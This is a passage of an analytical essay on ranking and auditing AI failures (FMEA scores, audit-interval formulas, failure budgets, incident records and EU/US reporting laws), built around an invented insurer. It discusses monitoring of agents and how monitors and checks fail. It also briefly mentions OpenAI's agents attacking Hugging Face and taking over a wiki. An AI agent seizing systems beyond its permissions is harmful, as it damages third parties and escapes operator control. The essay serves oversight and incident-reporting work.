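An RPN counts a detection delay twice if the severity score already includes it. Suppose a manager looks at C's total of €63,000 and raises its severity from 3 to 5, because the total seems too large for a minor nuisance. Most of that total comes from the 90 days before detection, which the detection score of 7 already reflects. C's new RPN of 245 therefore counts those days twice, and it is more than double E's 120.

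Occurrence can also be counted twice. If severity means harm per day, it already includes the number of cases, and an occurrence score based on cases per day counts them again. The insurer avoids both problems by limiting severity to the harm from one case. Its three scores then represent harm per case, cases per day and duration, which multiply to give total harm.

This rule is less useful when the harm in each case depends on when the mistake is discovered. A wrongly rejected customer who can still appeal on day 60 loses less than one who learns of the mistake after the deadline. The insurer could split such a failure into two entries, one for customers who can still appeal and one for those who can't, or it could skip the scores and estimate the total directly. The fact that some teams count detection twice is not a good reason to leave it out altogether.

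### Minor silent failures and severe loud ones

Critics also object that the RPN can rank a trivial failure as high as a deadly one, or higher. Quality Digest (2020) compares a fault with severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3 with another that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240. Inspectors will catch almost all cases of the first fault, but any they miss can kill someone. The second will usually get past them but can only annoy customers.

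The RPN's ranking could be justified here if inspectors caught enough of the deadly faults to bring their expected harm below that of thousands of annoyances. But the team can't tell from a score of 3 whether inspectors miss one fault in a hundred or one in a million, and they would need to know that before accepting the risk.

To deal with this, the older car-industry manual required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, according to Quality Digest. Another remedy is to multiply only severity and occurrence, but Barsalou points out that this still gives the two equal weight and ignores detection.

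Action priority gets both of these examples right, but it doesn't always put a severe failure first. For example, suppose the assistant could publish the medical records of 100,000 customers. This would be rare, and an alarm would reveal it within an hour, so the insurer might score it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. Its RPN would be 40, well below C's 147, and its severity times occurrence would be 20, lower than for any of the five existing entries. Its action priority would be Low, the same as for missing documents in a summary.

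A leak of medical records does not belong at the bottom of the list, because the harm is irreversible within minutes and an alarm within the hour doesn't help much. Of these rules, only the older manual's override would flag such a leak for attention, so the override is worth keeping with any method. It works best if the team reserves the top scores for harm that nobody can undo. If half the entries in the register score 9 or 10, the override no longer singles out the ones that need attention first.

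### Whether detectability determines severity

Pandey and Singh avoid the problem of combining the two factors by arguing that detectability almost entirely determines severity. If they are right, an organisation could rank its failures solely by how hard they are to detect. Their evidence is the five faults in their catalogue of gateway software.

The catalogue can't establish the claim, because it gives no severity scores and describes all five faults as serious. In one of the three loud faults, a counter failed to register that some requests had ended. Once enough of these requests had built up, the gateway permanently rejected every new request from the affected customer, although none was in progress. Another loud fault briefly blocked all traffic whenever a routine health check ran, which could be every ten seconds. A customer locked out of a service would not consider the fault mild,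 and the error messages didn't end the lockout.

The two silent faults do show that a fault can last because it is silent, as the scrambled tool instructions did. Pandey and Singh also acknowledge that others might want a third category, such as recovery time, and that they found two of the five faults with a test designed to stress the parts of the software where those faults were.

The claim is more plausible for total harm, because duration will largely determine the order if it varies much more than daily harm does. This is true of the insurer's four measurable failures, which lasted from 1 to 185 days, while their daily harm ranged only from €667 to €8,000. Ranking them by duration alone gives B, C, E, A, which is the order of their totals with C and E swapped.

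These figures are invented, and real ones can differ. In ACFE's fraud data, losses from frauds by executives are 9.5 times those from frauds by ordinary employees, and the longer duration of executives' frauds would explain at most about half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Detectability is therefore an important part of total harm, but an organisation that ranked failures by it alone would put a year of missing commas above an hour of leaked medical records.

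### How people rank failures and harms from AI

Recent work on AI has mostly replaced the detection score with other factors. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) propose ranking the failures of AI agents by severity, probability and exposure. Exposure covers how much of the system a failure affects and how long its effects last. They argue that traditional FMEA does not fully capture this context.

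Their choice makes sense for sorting problems that a monitor has already found. Analysts no longer need to score how hard those problems are to detect, so what matters is how far each one has spread and how long it has been going on.

The researchers tested the method on an agent that checked financial documents for an audit. The agent had two known faults: one component read every document as if it were an invoice, and another was supposed to compare documents but never received any. They created documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of these they also made a version with one deliberate error, such as a wrong total, so there were 220 runs.

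The monitors produced 10,453 findings. A fixed rule sent those rated "critical" to people and those rated "marginal" to automatic tracking, which left 243 for people to read, a 43-fold reduction. This shows less than it seems to, because 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system as missing documents. Boston and colleagues disclose this and calculate a larger reduction, 445-fold, without those findings. Reducing the number of findings is useful only if the right ones still reach people.

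It may not have done so. The fault that treated every document as an invoice produced 10,057 findings, all marginal, so the rule sent them all to automatic tracking. Yet the study concludes that faults of this kind made runs with deliberate errors look the same as runs without them. The invoice fault was therefore one of the most important problems in the system, but the rule put it among the findings that nobody had to read.

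The full method might have avoided this, because a fault that affects every run should score high on exposure. But the experiment sorted findings by severity alone. Boston and colleagues explain that a single artificial system couldn't provide realistic figures for probability and exposure, so their proposed combination of all three factors remains untested.

The deliberate errors also show the limit of ranking only what monitors report. No sorting rule could have moved them up the list, because nothing distinguished them from ordinary documents. An organisation therefore needs a second list of failures that could happen without producing any finding, and detectability still matters in ranking that list.

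Pan and colleagues keep detection separate from risk. Their FMEA for AI lists the signals that would reveal each failure but doesn't score them. They estimate the risk from safety violations as:

Risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

They then measure undetected severe actions and time to detection separately. This avoids double counting, but the average severity can be hard to estimate because most violations do little damage and a few do a great deal. For example, if 999 violations in 1,000 cost €1 each and one costs €100,000, the average is about €101. A team that had seen 500 violations would have a 61% chance of never having seen a €100,000 violation, and would then estimate the average at €1.

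AI developers have to compare harms as different as fraud and psychological distress. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) divides them into physical, psychological, economic and societal harms and harms to individual autonomy. For each, the company considers "likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution, and mitigation feasibility".

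This list includes who is affected and how long the harm lasts, which the RPN doesn't measure directly, but it leaves out detectability. A silent failure can still get more attention because of its duration, but only if somebody expects it to last, and people tend to estimate duration from failures they have already found. Anthropic also gives no weights or rule for combining the factors. It describes the approach as still evolving, and a company may reasonably prefer judgement to a formula for such different harms. But without a rule, outsiders can't tell why one harm came before another, or whether two of the company's own teams would agree.

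### Whether some parties should count for more

None of the formulas above accounts for who bears the harm. An €800 loss gets the same severity score whether the insurer or a customer bears it, unless the person scoring it adjusts the score. There are several reasons to do so, and they don't all lead to the same adjustment.

One consideration is consent. Many people think it is worse to impose a risk on others than to accept one for oneself. The insurer chose to use the assistant and keeps the savings, but a neighbour whose car repairs go unpaid because the assistant rejected a policyholder's claim never agreed to its use and gains nothing from it. Li and colleagues found that most recorded harm from generative AI fell on people who hadn't used it.

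It is hard to say who has consented, though. The insurer's customers chose the company, but few would have known that an AI system would decide their claims, and none agreed to a wrong decision. Its claims staff could refuse to use the assistant only by risking their jobs. If consent has to be informed and free, hardly anyone but the insurer has given it, and weighting harms by consent would only separate the firm from everyone else. That might usefully correct for firms' tendency to notice their own losses first, but a firm can achieve much the same by keeping harm to others in a separate column.

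Giving extra weight to people who can't complain can count the same fact twice, because their silence already makes a failure harder to detect. They seem to have an especially strong claim to extra weight, since no one else will raise the problem for them. But if B scores 9 for detection because customers can't recognise a wrong rejection, the score already reflects that disadvantage. Extra weight would be justified only by a further disadvantage, such as being unable to obtain a remedy even after the insurer finds the mistake.

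Vulnerability changes the harm itself, so it belongs in the severity score. Anthropic mentions children, marginalised communities and people in crisis as groups that might be at heightened risk in some situations. For the insurer, a customer who can't pay the rent without the €800 suffers more than one with savings. To score this, the insurer would need information about its customers' circumstances, which it may not have and perhaps shouldn't collect.

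The main argument against explicit weights is that there is no agreed way to choose them, so a manager could pick whatever numbers produced the order she already wanted. Equal treatment also matters morally in itself, and a regulator might ask why an injury to one person counted for less than the same injury to another. Supporters of weights can answer that a ranking without them is not neutral either, because counting every euro equally favours those with more euros to lose.

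Before debating the right weight, the insurer can calculate how large a weight would change the order. On the totals, C would move above E if the insurer counted €1 of harm to its staff as more than about €1.52 of its own money. Reasonable people could disagree about that, so the order of C and E depends on a value judgement. E would move above B only if the insurer counted €1 of its own money as more than €15 of its customers' money. That would be very hard to defend in public, so B comes before E.

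## Using the ordering to set reviews, audits and reports

Most of the ranking methods put failures B and D at or near the top of the insurer's register, but a ranking doesn't determine when to look for each failure. A crash like A sets off an alarm within the hour, which prompts a review, but someone has to schedule searches for the other four because nothing prompts a review of them.

### Alarms and a way to stop the system

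An alarm is most useful if the organisation can also stop the harm before it has found the cause. Failure A costs customers about €330 an hour. The alarm comes within an hour, but the repair takes most of a day, so a faster alarm would save them little. The insurer would save customers far more by sending claims with photographs to its staff as soon as crashes pass a set level.

For leaks of medical records, the insurer would need a check that blocks the release beforehand, because even stopping the system immediately would be too late.

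Alarms can also fail. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, the gateway went down for nine hours and none of three alarms reached the operator. A filter for quiet hours muted both message channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was running. The operators then required every alert about a component to use a route that still works when that component fails.

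### The case for real-time detection

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues for automated monitors that watch an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either halt it or call in a person. Its contributors, who come from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, argue that these monitors are needed because agents act directly, for instance by moving money, so a mistake can do harm before anyone reads the output.

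The strength of the monitoring should depend on three factors:

- Stakes are high if the agent handles sensitive data, works in a regulated high-risk field or can create legal liability. They are low if it schedules meetings or summarises content.
- Reversibility is low if the agent sends messages, deletes data or starts payments, and high if it works in a test environment.
- Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more layers of checks than one with a fixed workflow.

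In Failure E, for example, the assistant starts payments, which are hard to recover, so the insurer could hold unusually large ones until a clerk has looked at them. This might stop some overpayments on the first day, whereas the register lists the time to detection as 30 days.

The approach is less suited to failure B because each wrong rejection looks like an ordinary one. A monitor that flagged 80% of wrong rejections and 5% of correct ones would flag eight wrong rejections and nine or ten correct ones a day, few enough for staff to check. But to build it, the insurer would have to know what distinguishes wrong rejections from correct ones, and if it knew that, it could probably correct the assistant directly.

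Failure C would get little attention because summarising content is one of the report's examples of low stakes, yet C cost about €63,000 in 95 days. In D, a complaint is missing from a monthly total, so a monitor may have no unusual action to flag.

Reversibility also depends partly on how soon a failure is detected, since a wrong rejection is much easier to undo after two weeks than after six months. Sorting actions into reversible and irreversible hides the effect of this delay.

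Partnership on AI acknowledges that no single control catches everything, that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its users or miss critical failures. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents in the numbers companies are deploying. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that today's agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records that monitoring needs.

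Real-time detection and scheduled searches therefore serve different purposes. In its monitoring guide, Spain's AI regulator asks for both continuous monitoring with alerts to catch sudden changes and regular tests of accuracy and performance, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

### How often to search for a hidden failure

Frequent audits cost money, while infrequent ones let failures run for longer. The best interval balances these two costs.

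Let c be the cost of one audit and T the number of days between audits, so that auditing costs c ÷ T a day. Let r be the rate at which failures begin, in failures per day, and h the harm that a failure does each day. A failure is equally likely to begin at any time between two audits, so it runs for T ÷ 2 days on average before the next one and does hT ÷ 2 of harm. Multiplying this by r gives the average harm per day, counting the days when nothing is wrong:

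Cost per day = c ÷ T + r h T ÷ 2

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the slope is zero:

−c ÷ T² + r h ÷ 2 = 0

T = √(2c ÷ (r h))

Suppose an audit consists of reviewing 100 claims for half an hour each, at €40 an hour, so c is €2,000, and each kind of failure begins about once in 500 days. The best interval between audits is then about 16 days for B, with h at €8,000 a day, about 26 days for E, at €3,000, and about 55 days for C, at €667. B does twelve times as much daily harm as C but needs audits only about three and a half times as often, because the best audit frequency rises with the square root of daily harm.

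If the insurer audits for B every 16 days, the audits and the remaining harm together cost about €253 a day. If it does no audits and B runs for 180 days each time, the harm averages €2,880 a day. Neither figure includes harm during repair, which doesn't depend on the audit interval.

The insurer can only guess at r, but a rough guess is good enough. If the true r is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

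The formula also assumes that failures are rare, so that two of the same kind seldom begin between audits, and that every audit finds any failure that is present. The first assumption is reasonable here, since the chance that B begins in a given 16 days is about 3%. The second is too optimistic. Under the rule that the insurer investigates after three errors in 100 rejected claims, an audit recognises B only about 77% of the time. If each audit finds the failure with probability q, the average wait is:

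T × (1 ÷ q − 1 ÷ 2)

With q at 0.77, the best interval for B falls from about 16 days to between 12 and 13.

Even this assumes that the next audit is as likely to find a failure as the one that missed it. If an audit misses a failure because nobody thought to look for it, as in most of the incidents that Wu reviewed, every later audit will probably miss it too. Auditors should therefore spend some of their time reading outputs without a checklist.

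Wu's operators also tried having a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code. But it also reported that a text was truncated when it wasn't, so a model that reviews output needs testing like any other check.

Failures don't begin evenly over time either, because many follow a change such as a new model version. If B were 20 times as likely to begin in the week after an update, the best interval in that week would be three or four days. Sidhu and colleagues similarly recommend recalibrating monitors at fixed intervals and after events such as model updates.

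Deadlines can set an upper limit on the interval between audits. For a failure that does €100 of harm a day, the formula gives 141 days, but the insurer's customers have only 90 days to appeal, so the insurer should audit at intervals well under 90 days.

The most important choice is whose harm to include in h. The insurer pays for the audits, but its customers bear the harm in B. If the insurer counted only its own losses, h would be zero or negative, and an insurer following the formula would never audit for B.

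Failure D has no figure for h, but its harm happens when the monthly return goes out, so checks can be timed to that date. A check the day before can prevent the harm, which a check the day after can only shorten.

**A schedule for the insurer (all figures invented)**

| Entry | What prompts a review | Check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crash on photographs | An alarm | Switch to manual handling when crashes pass a set level | Continuously |
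| B: valid claims rejected | The calendar | Review 100 rejected claims | Every two weeks, and soon after each model update |
| C: documents omitted | The calendar | Compare summaries with the claims files | Every eight weeks, or continuously if a program can do it |
| D: complaints undercounted | The calendar | Compare the return with an independent complaints log | Before each monthly return |
| E: claims overpaid | The calendar, and an alert for large payments | Review 100 approved claims, and hold large payments | Every four weeks |

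The schedule should change as the insurer learns. Once an audit has found B, the insurer may be able to write an automatic check for it and spend the audit time elsewhere. Wu's record suggests that fixing the fault alone is not enough. After the operators repaired a missing import (a line that loads code a program needs) in one script, an automatic tool introduced the same fault in eight others two days later. When they wrote a scanner that checked all the code for a fault, that fault had not recurred by the end of the study, although the study was short.

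### Planting faults to test the checks

An audit may find nothing because the system is working or because the audit missed a fault. To tell which, an organisation can plant a known fault and see whether anyone notices it. Engineers who run large websites do something similar in chaos engineering, deliberately breaking parts of a service to see whether the rest keeps working.

Wu's operators ran a sabotage test of this kind on every new check. Besides the 67 checks that ran no code, the tests exposed checks that could never fail because they searched for a piece of text and found it in their own instructions. The operators also ran 16 larger scenarios, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after the operators had added new checks in response to earlier misses.

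Adding single wrong rejections to the reviewers' files tests only whether they recognise individual errors. The insurer could also add ten a day for a month to a test copy of the claims data, to see whether anyone notices the pattern and reports it. For D, it could remove 20 complaints from a copy of the monthly return and see whether the comparison with the log reveals the gap. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, and no planted decision should reach a customer.

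Even if reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Planted faults can also make targets for time to detection more reliable. Sidhu and colleagues recommend setting these targets according to a system's risk and taking further steps, such as an external audit, when detection takes longer than the target. However, an organisation can measure detection time only for failures it has found, so discovering a two-year-old failure makes its record look worse. With a planted fault, the organisation knows the start date and gains nothing by leaving it undiscovered.

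### Failure budgets

An organisation also needs to decide how many failures it will tolerate. Bajaj proposes a failure budget that depends on what people use a system for, because the same model may help one team search internal documents and another decide who gets credit.

| Use | Examples | Budget per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service, claims assistance | 5 |
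| Internal productivity | Internal search, summaries | 20 |
| Experimental | Prototypes | 100 |

Failures count by severity, with a weight of 3 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. The share of the budget that a system has used is:

Utilisation = weighted failures ÷ (requests ÷ 1,000) ÷ budget

Bajaj rates a system as healthy below 50%, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, "warning" from 80% to 100%, and in breach above 100%.

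Her worked example contains an error. A credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month, with one failure rated critical and one rated high. The weighted total is 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget of 1. Her table gives 50% and a status of "warning". By her own thresholds, 5% is healthy, and even 50% would only be "elevated". The budget is also generous at this volume, since the system could make 33 critical mistakes a month, perhaps wrongly refusing 33 people credit, and stay within it.

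More seriously, the formula counts only observed failures. Claims assistance is one of Bajaj's customer-facing uses, so the insurer's budget for 2,000 claims a day is ten weighted failures. If each wrong rejection in B is of medium severity, B alone uses the entire budget every day. But nobody observes any of these rejections for 180 days, so the utilisation from B is zero and the system looks healthy. Failure A produces 400 visible failures in a day, which use 20 times that day's budget even at the lowest weight. Such a budget would therefore draw attention to A, which cost €8,000, and away from B, which cost €1.48 million.

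A budget that counts only detected failures could also discourage teams from looking for them, since a team that improves its audits will find more failures and use up its budget sooner. Bajaj describes the limit for decision-critical uses as an undetected failure rate of 0.1%. Limiting undetected failures would avoid this problem, but her formula can't count them.

The insurer could instead estimate the total from a random sample. If reviewers find four wrong decisions in 100 rejected claims and recognise 80% of errors, the best estimate is that 5% of rejections are wrong, or ten a day, which would use the whole budget. Even if reviewers found no errors in the 100 claims, there could still be about nine wrong rejections a day, so the sample couldn't show that the insurer was comfortably within its budget. Reporting the number of cases reviewed next to the utilisation would show readers how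 much evidence supports a low figure.

### What to record about each incident

Four facts about a detected failure are especially useful for setting the next schedule: when it began, when someone noticed it, who noticed it, and whom it harmed. The two dates give the time to detection. Knowing who noticed the failure shows which discovery channel worked, and knowing whom it harmed shows which parties the checks are failing to protect.

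Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template that covers most of this. It has fields for the start, detection and end dates, and for whether each is known, estimated or unknown. It defines the end as the restoration of normal functioning, which removes an ambiguity in the European Commission's template. It also records the affected parties and counts users and non-users separately, which makes non-users harder to overlook. But it has a field only for the role of the person filing the report, not for who first noticed the failure. The person filing may be a compliance officer writing weeks after a customer complained.

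**An incident record for failure B (invented)**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start date | 1 March 2026 (estimated) |
| Date noticed | 28 August 2026 (known) |
| Who noticed, and how | A claims reviewer, in a random audit |
| End date | 2 September 2026 (known) |
| Parties affected | 1,850 customers, and an unknown number of outsiders to whom they owed money |

The start date will often be the hardest to fill in. The insurer could look for a change to the model or its instructions, or review rejected claims from earlier and earlier months until it finds no more of the errors. If the insurer deletes documents after 90 days, it may never establish the date. In that case, an estimate marked as such is better than a blank field or the date of discovery.

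### When a long failure counts as one incident

The record above counts B as one incident, but it could also count as 1,850 incidents, one for each customer, or six, one for each month. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, including when an incident begins and ends, whether repeated occurrences of a failure count once or many times, and how to count harm spread over many people or many deployments of the same model.

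The choice can change conclusions. Over the same eight weeks, Wu counts 22 incidents and at least 28 occasions when an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. In B, a single loss of €800 looks minor, and a rule that judged each case separately might never treat any case as serious.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) find this weakness in the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting. They argue that the guidance assumes one system and one occurrence, so it misses harm that builds up. Their examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement, through changes that would not individually look like incidents.

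For the insurer, the most practical rule is to count one incident per cause for each unbroken period, and to record the number of people and decisions separately. If B returned after the repair, the insurer would record a second incident and link it to the first. This rule keeps a long failure from adding 1,850 entries to the statistics, while still showing its size. It doesn't work as well when several causes overlap, or when systems at different companies cause harm together and no single company has a complete record.

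EU financial regulation partly addresses this problem. Under the rules that accompany the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), firms must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if the incidents share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident.

### What the reporting laws require

Some incidents must also go to a regulator. Four laws show how much the duties differ.

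| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 after a death, 2 for the most disruptive cases | 2 August 2026, with the main high-risk rules following later |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | 17 January 2025 |
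| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and a serious incident. The periods in the table are maximums. The two-day limit applies to widespread infringements of EU law and to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate the incident, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. This rule may make it harder to end a harm quickly, so a firm should save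 a copy of the system's state before repairing it.

Article 73 formally applies already, but it is doubtful how much it can require before December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that 2 August 2026 remained the start date for provisions the EU had not postponed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amending law postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Article 73 is outside that chapter, but it depends on the chapter's rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

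Even then, the insurer may have nothing to report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of ordinary property claims. If the assistant did count as high-risk, a wrong rejection might be reportable, since the Commission's draft guidance treats a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment as reportable, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Under the Act, providers that already have equivalent reporting obligations under other EU laws need only report breaches of fundamental rights.

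DORA is more likely to affect the insurer. It covers incidents in a financial firm's information systems and classifies them by criteria that include clients affected, duration, geographical spread, data loss and economic impact. An incident that affects critical services is generally major if it passes at least two thresholds. These include affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service, lasting more than 24 hours (or causing more than two hours of downtime for a critical service), and costing the firm more than €100,000.

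Failure A could exceed two of these thresholds on its first day, because it stops a fifth of the day's claims for more than two hours. B affects only ten customers a day, but it exceeds the duration threshold, and compensating the customers would take it past the cost threshold. However, DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of information systems, and bad decisions by a secure system may not fit that definition. The insurer might therefore have to report A but not B.

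The two American laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, so they would not cover the insurer. New York adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", and LawAI notes that Illinois's SB 315 uses it too. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. LawAI thinks it is far from clear that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face triggered a duty to report under these laws.

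European law has similar gaps. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the duty may not cover future incidents of this kind. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a wiki without demonstrated harm, and points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequence.

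### Deadlines that start at awareness

All four laws count the reporting deadline from when someone becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or determines that it has happened, not from when the failure begins. Suppose Article 73 applied to the insurer and B counted as a serious incident. An insurer that audited every two weeks might find B on day 10 and have to report it by day 25. If detection took the 180 days listed in the register, the deadline would be day 195. An insurer that never looked might never have a deadline, and it would also avoid the compensation, the bad publicity and any fine.

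This design makes sense because nobody can report a failure they don't know about. If the deadline ran from when the failure began, the insurer would already have missed it on the day it found B, and might prefer to repair the fault quietly. A deadline that runs from awareness at least gives a firm a reason to report promptly once it knows.

The deadline does not shorten the 180 days before the firm becomes aware of the failure, when almost all of B's harm occurs. A separate duty to look for failures can address this gap. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the UK's financial regulator criticised UBS and Goldman Sachs for how they tested their transaction reports, as well as for the errors themselves. Under rules like these, a firm can be faulted for failing to look.

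If every report gave both the date a failure started and the date it was detected, regulators could also see which firms take months to find their failures and ask how often those firms audit. Regulators would have to treat firms that find old failures through their own audits more leniently than firms that learn of them from journalists or the courts, because otherwise having to report the start date would give firms another reason not to look for failures.
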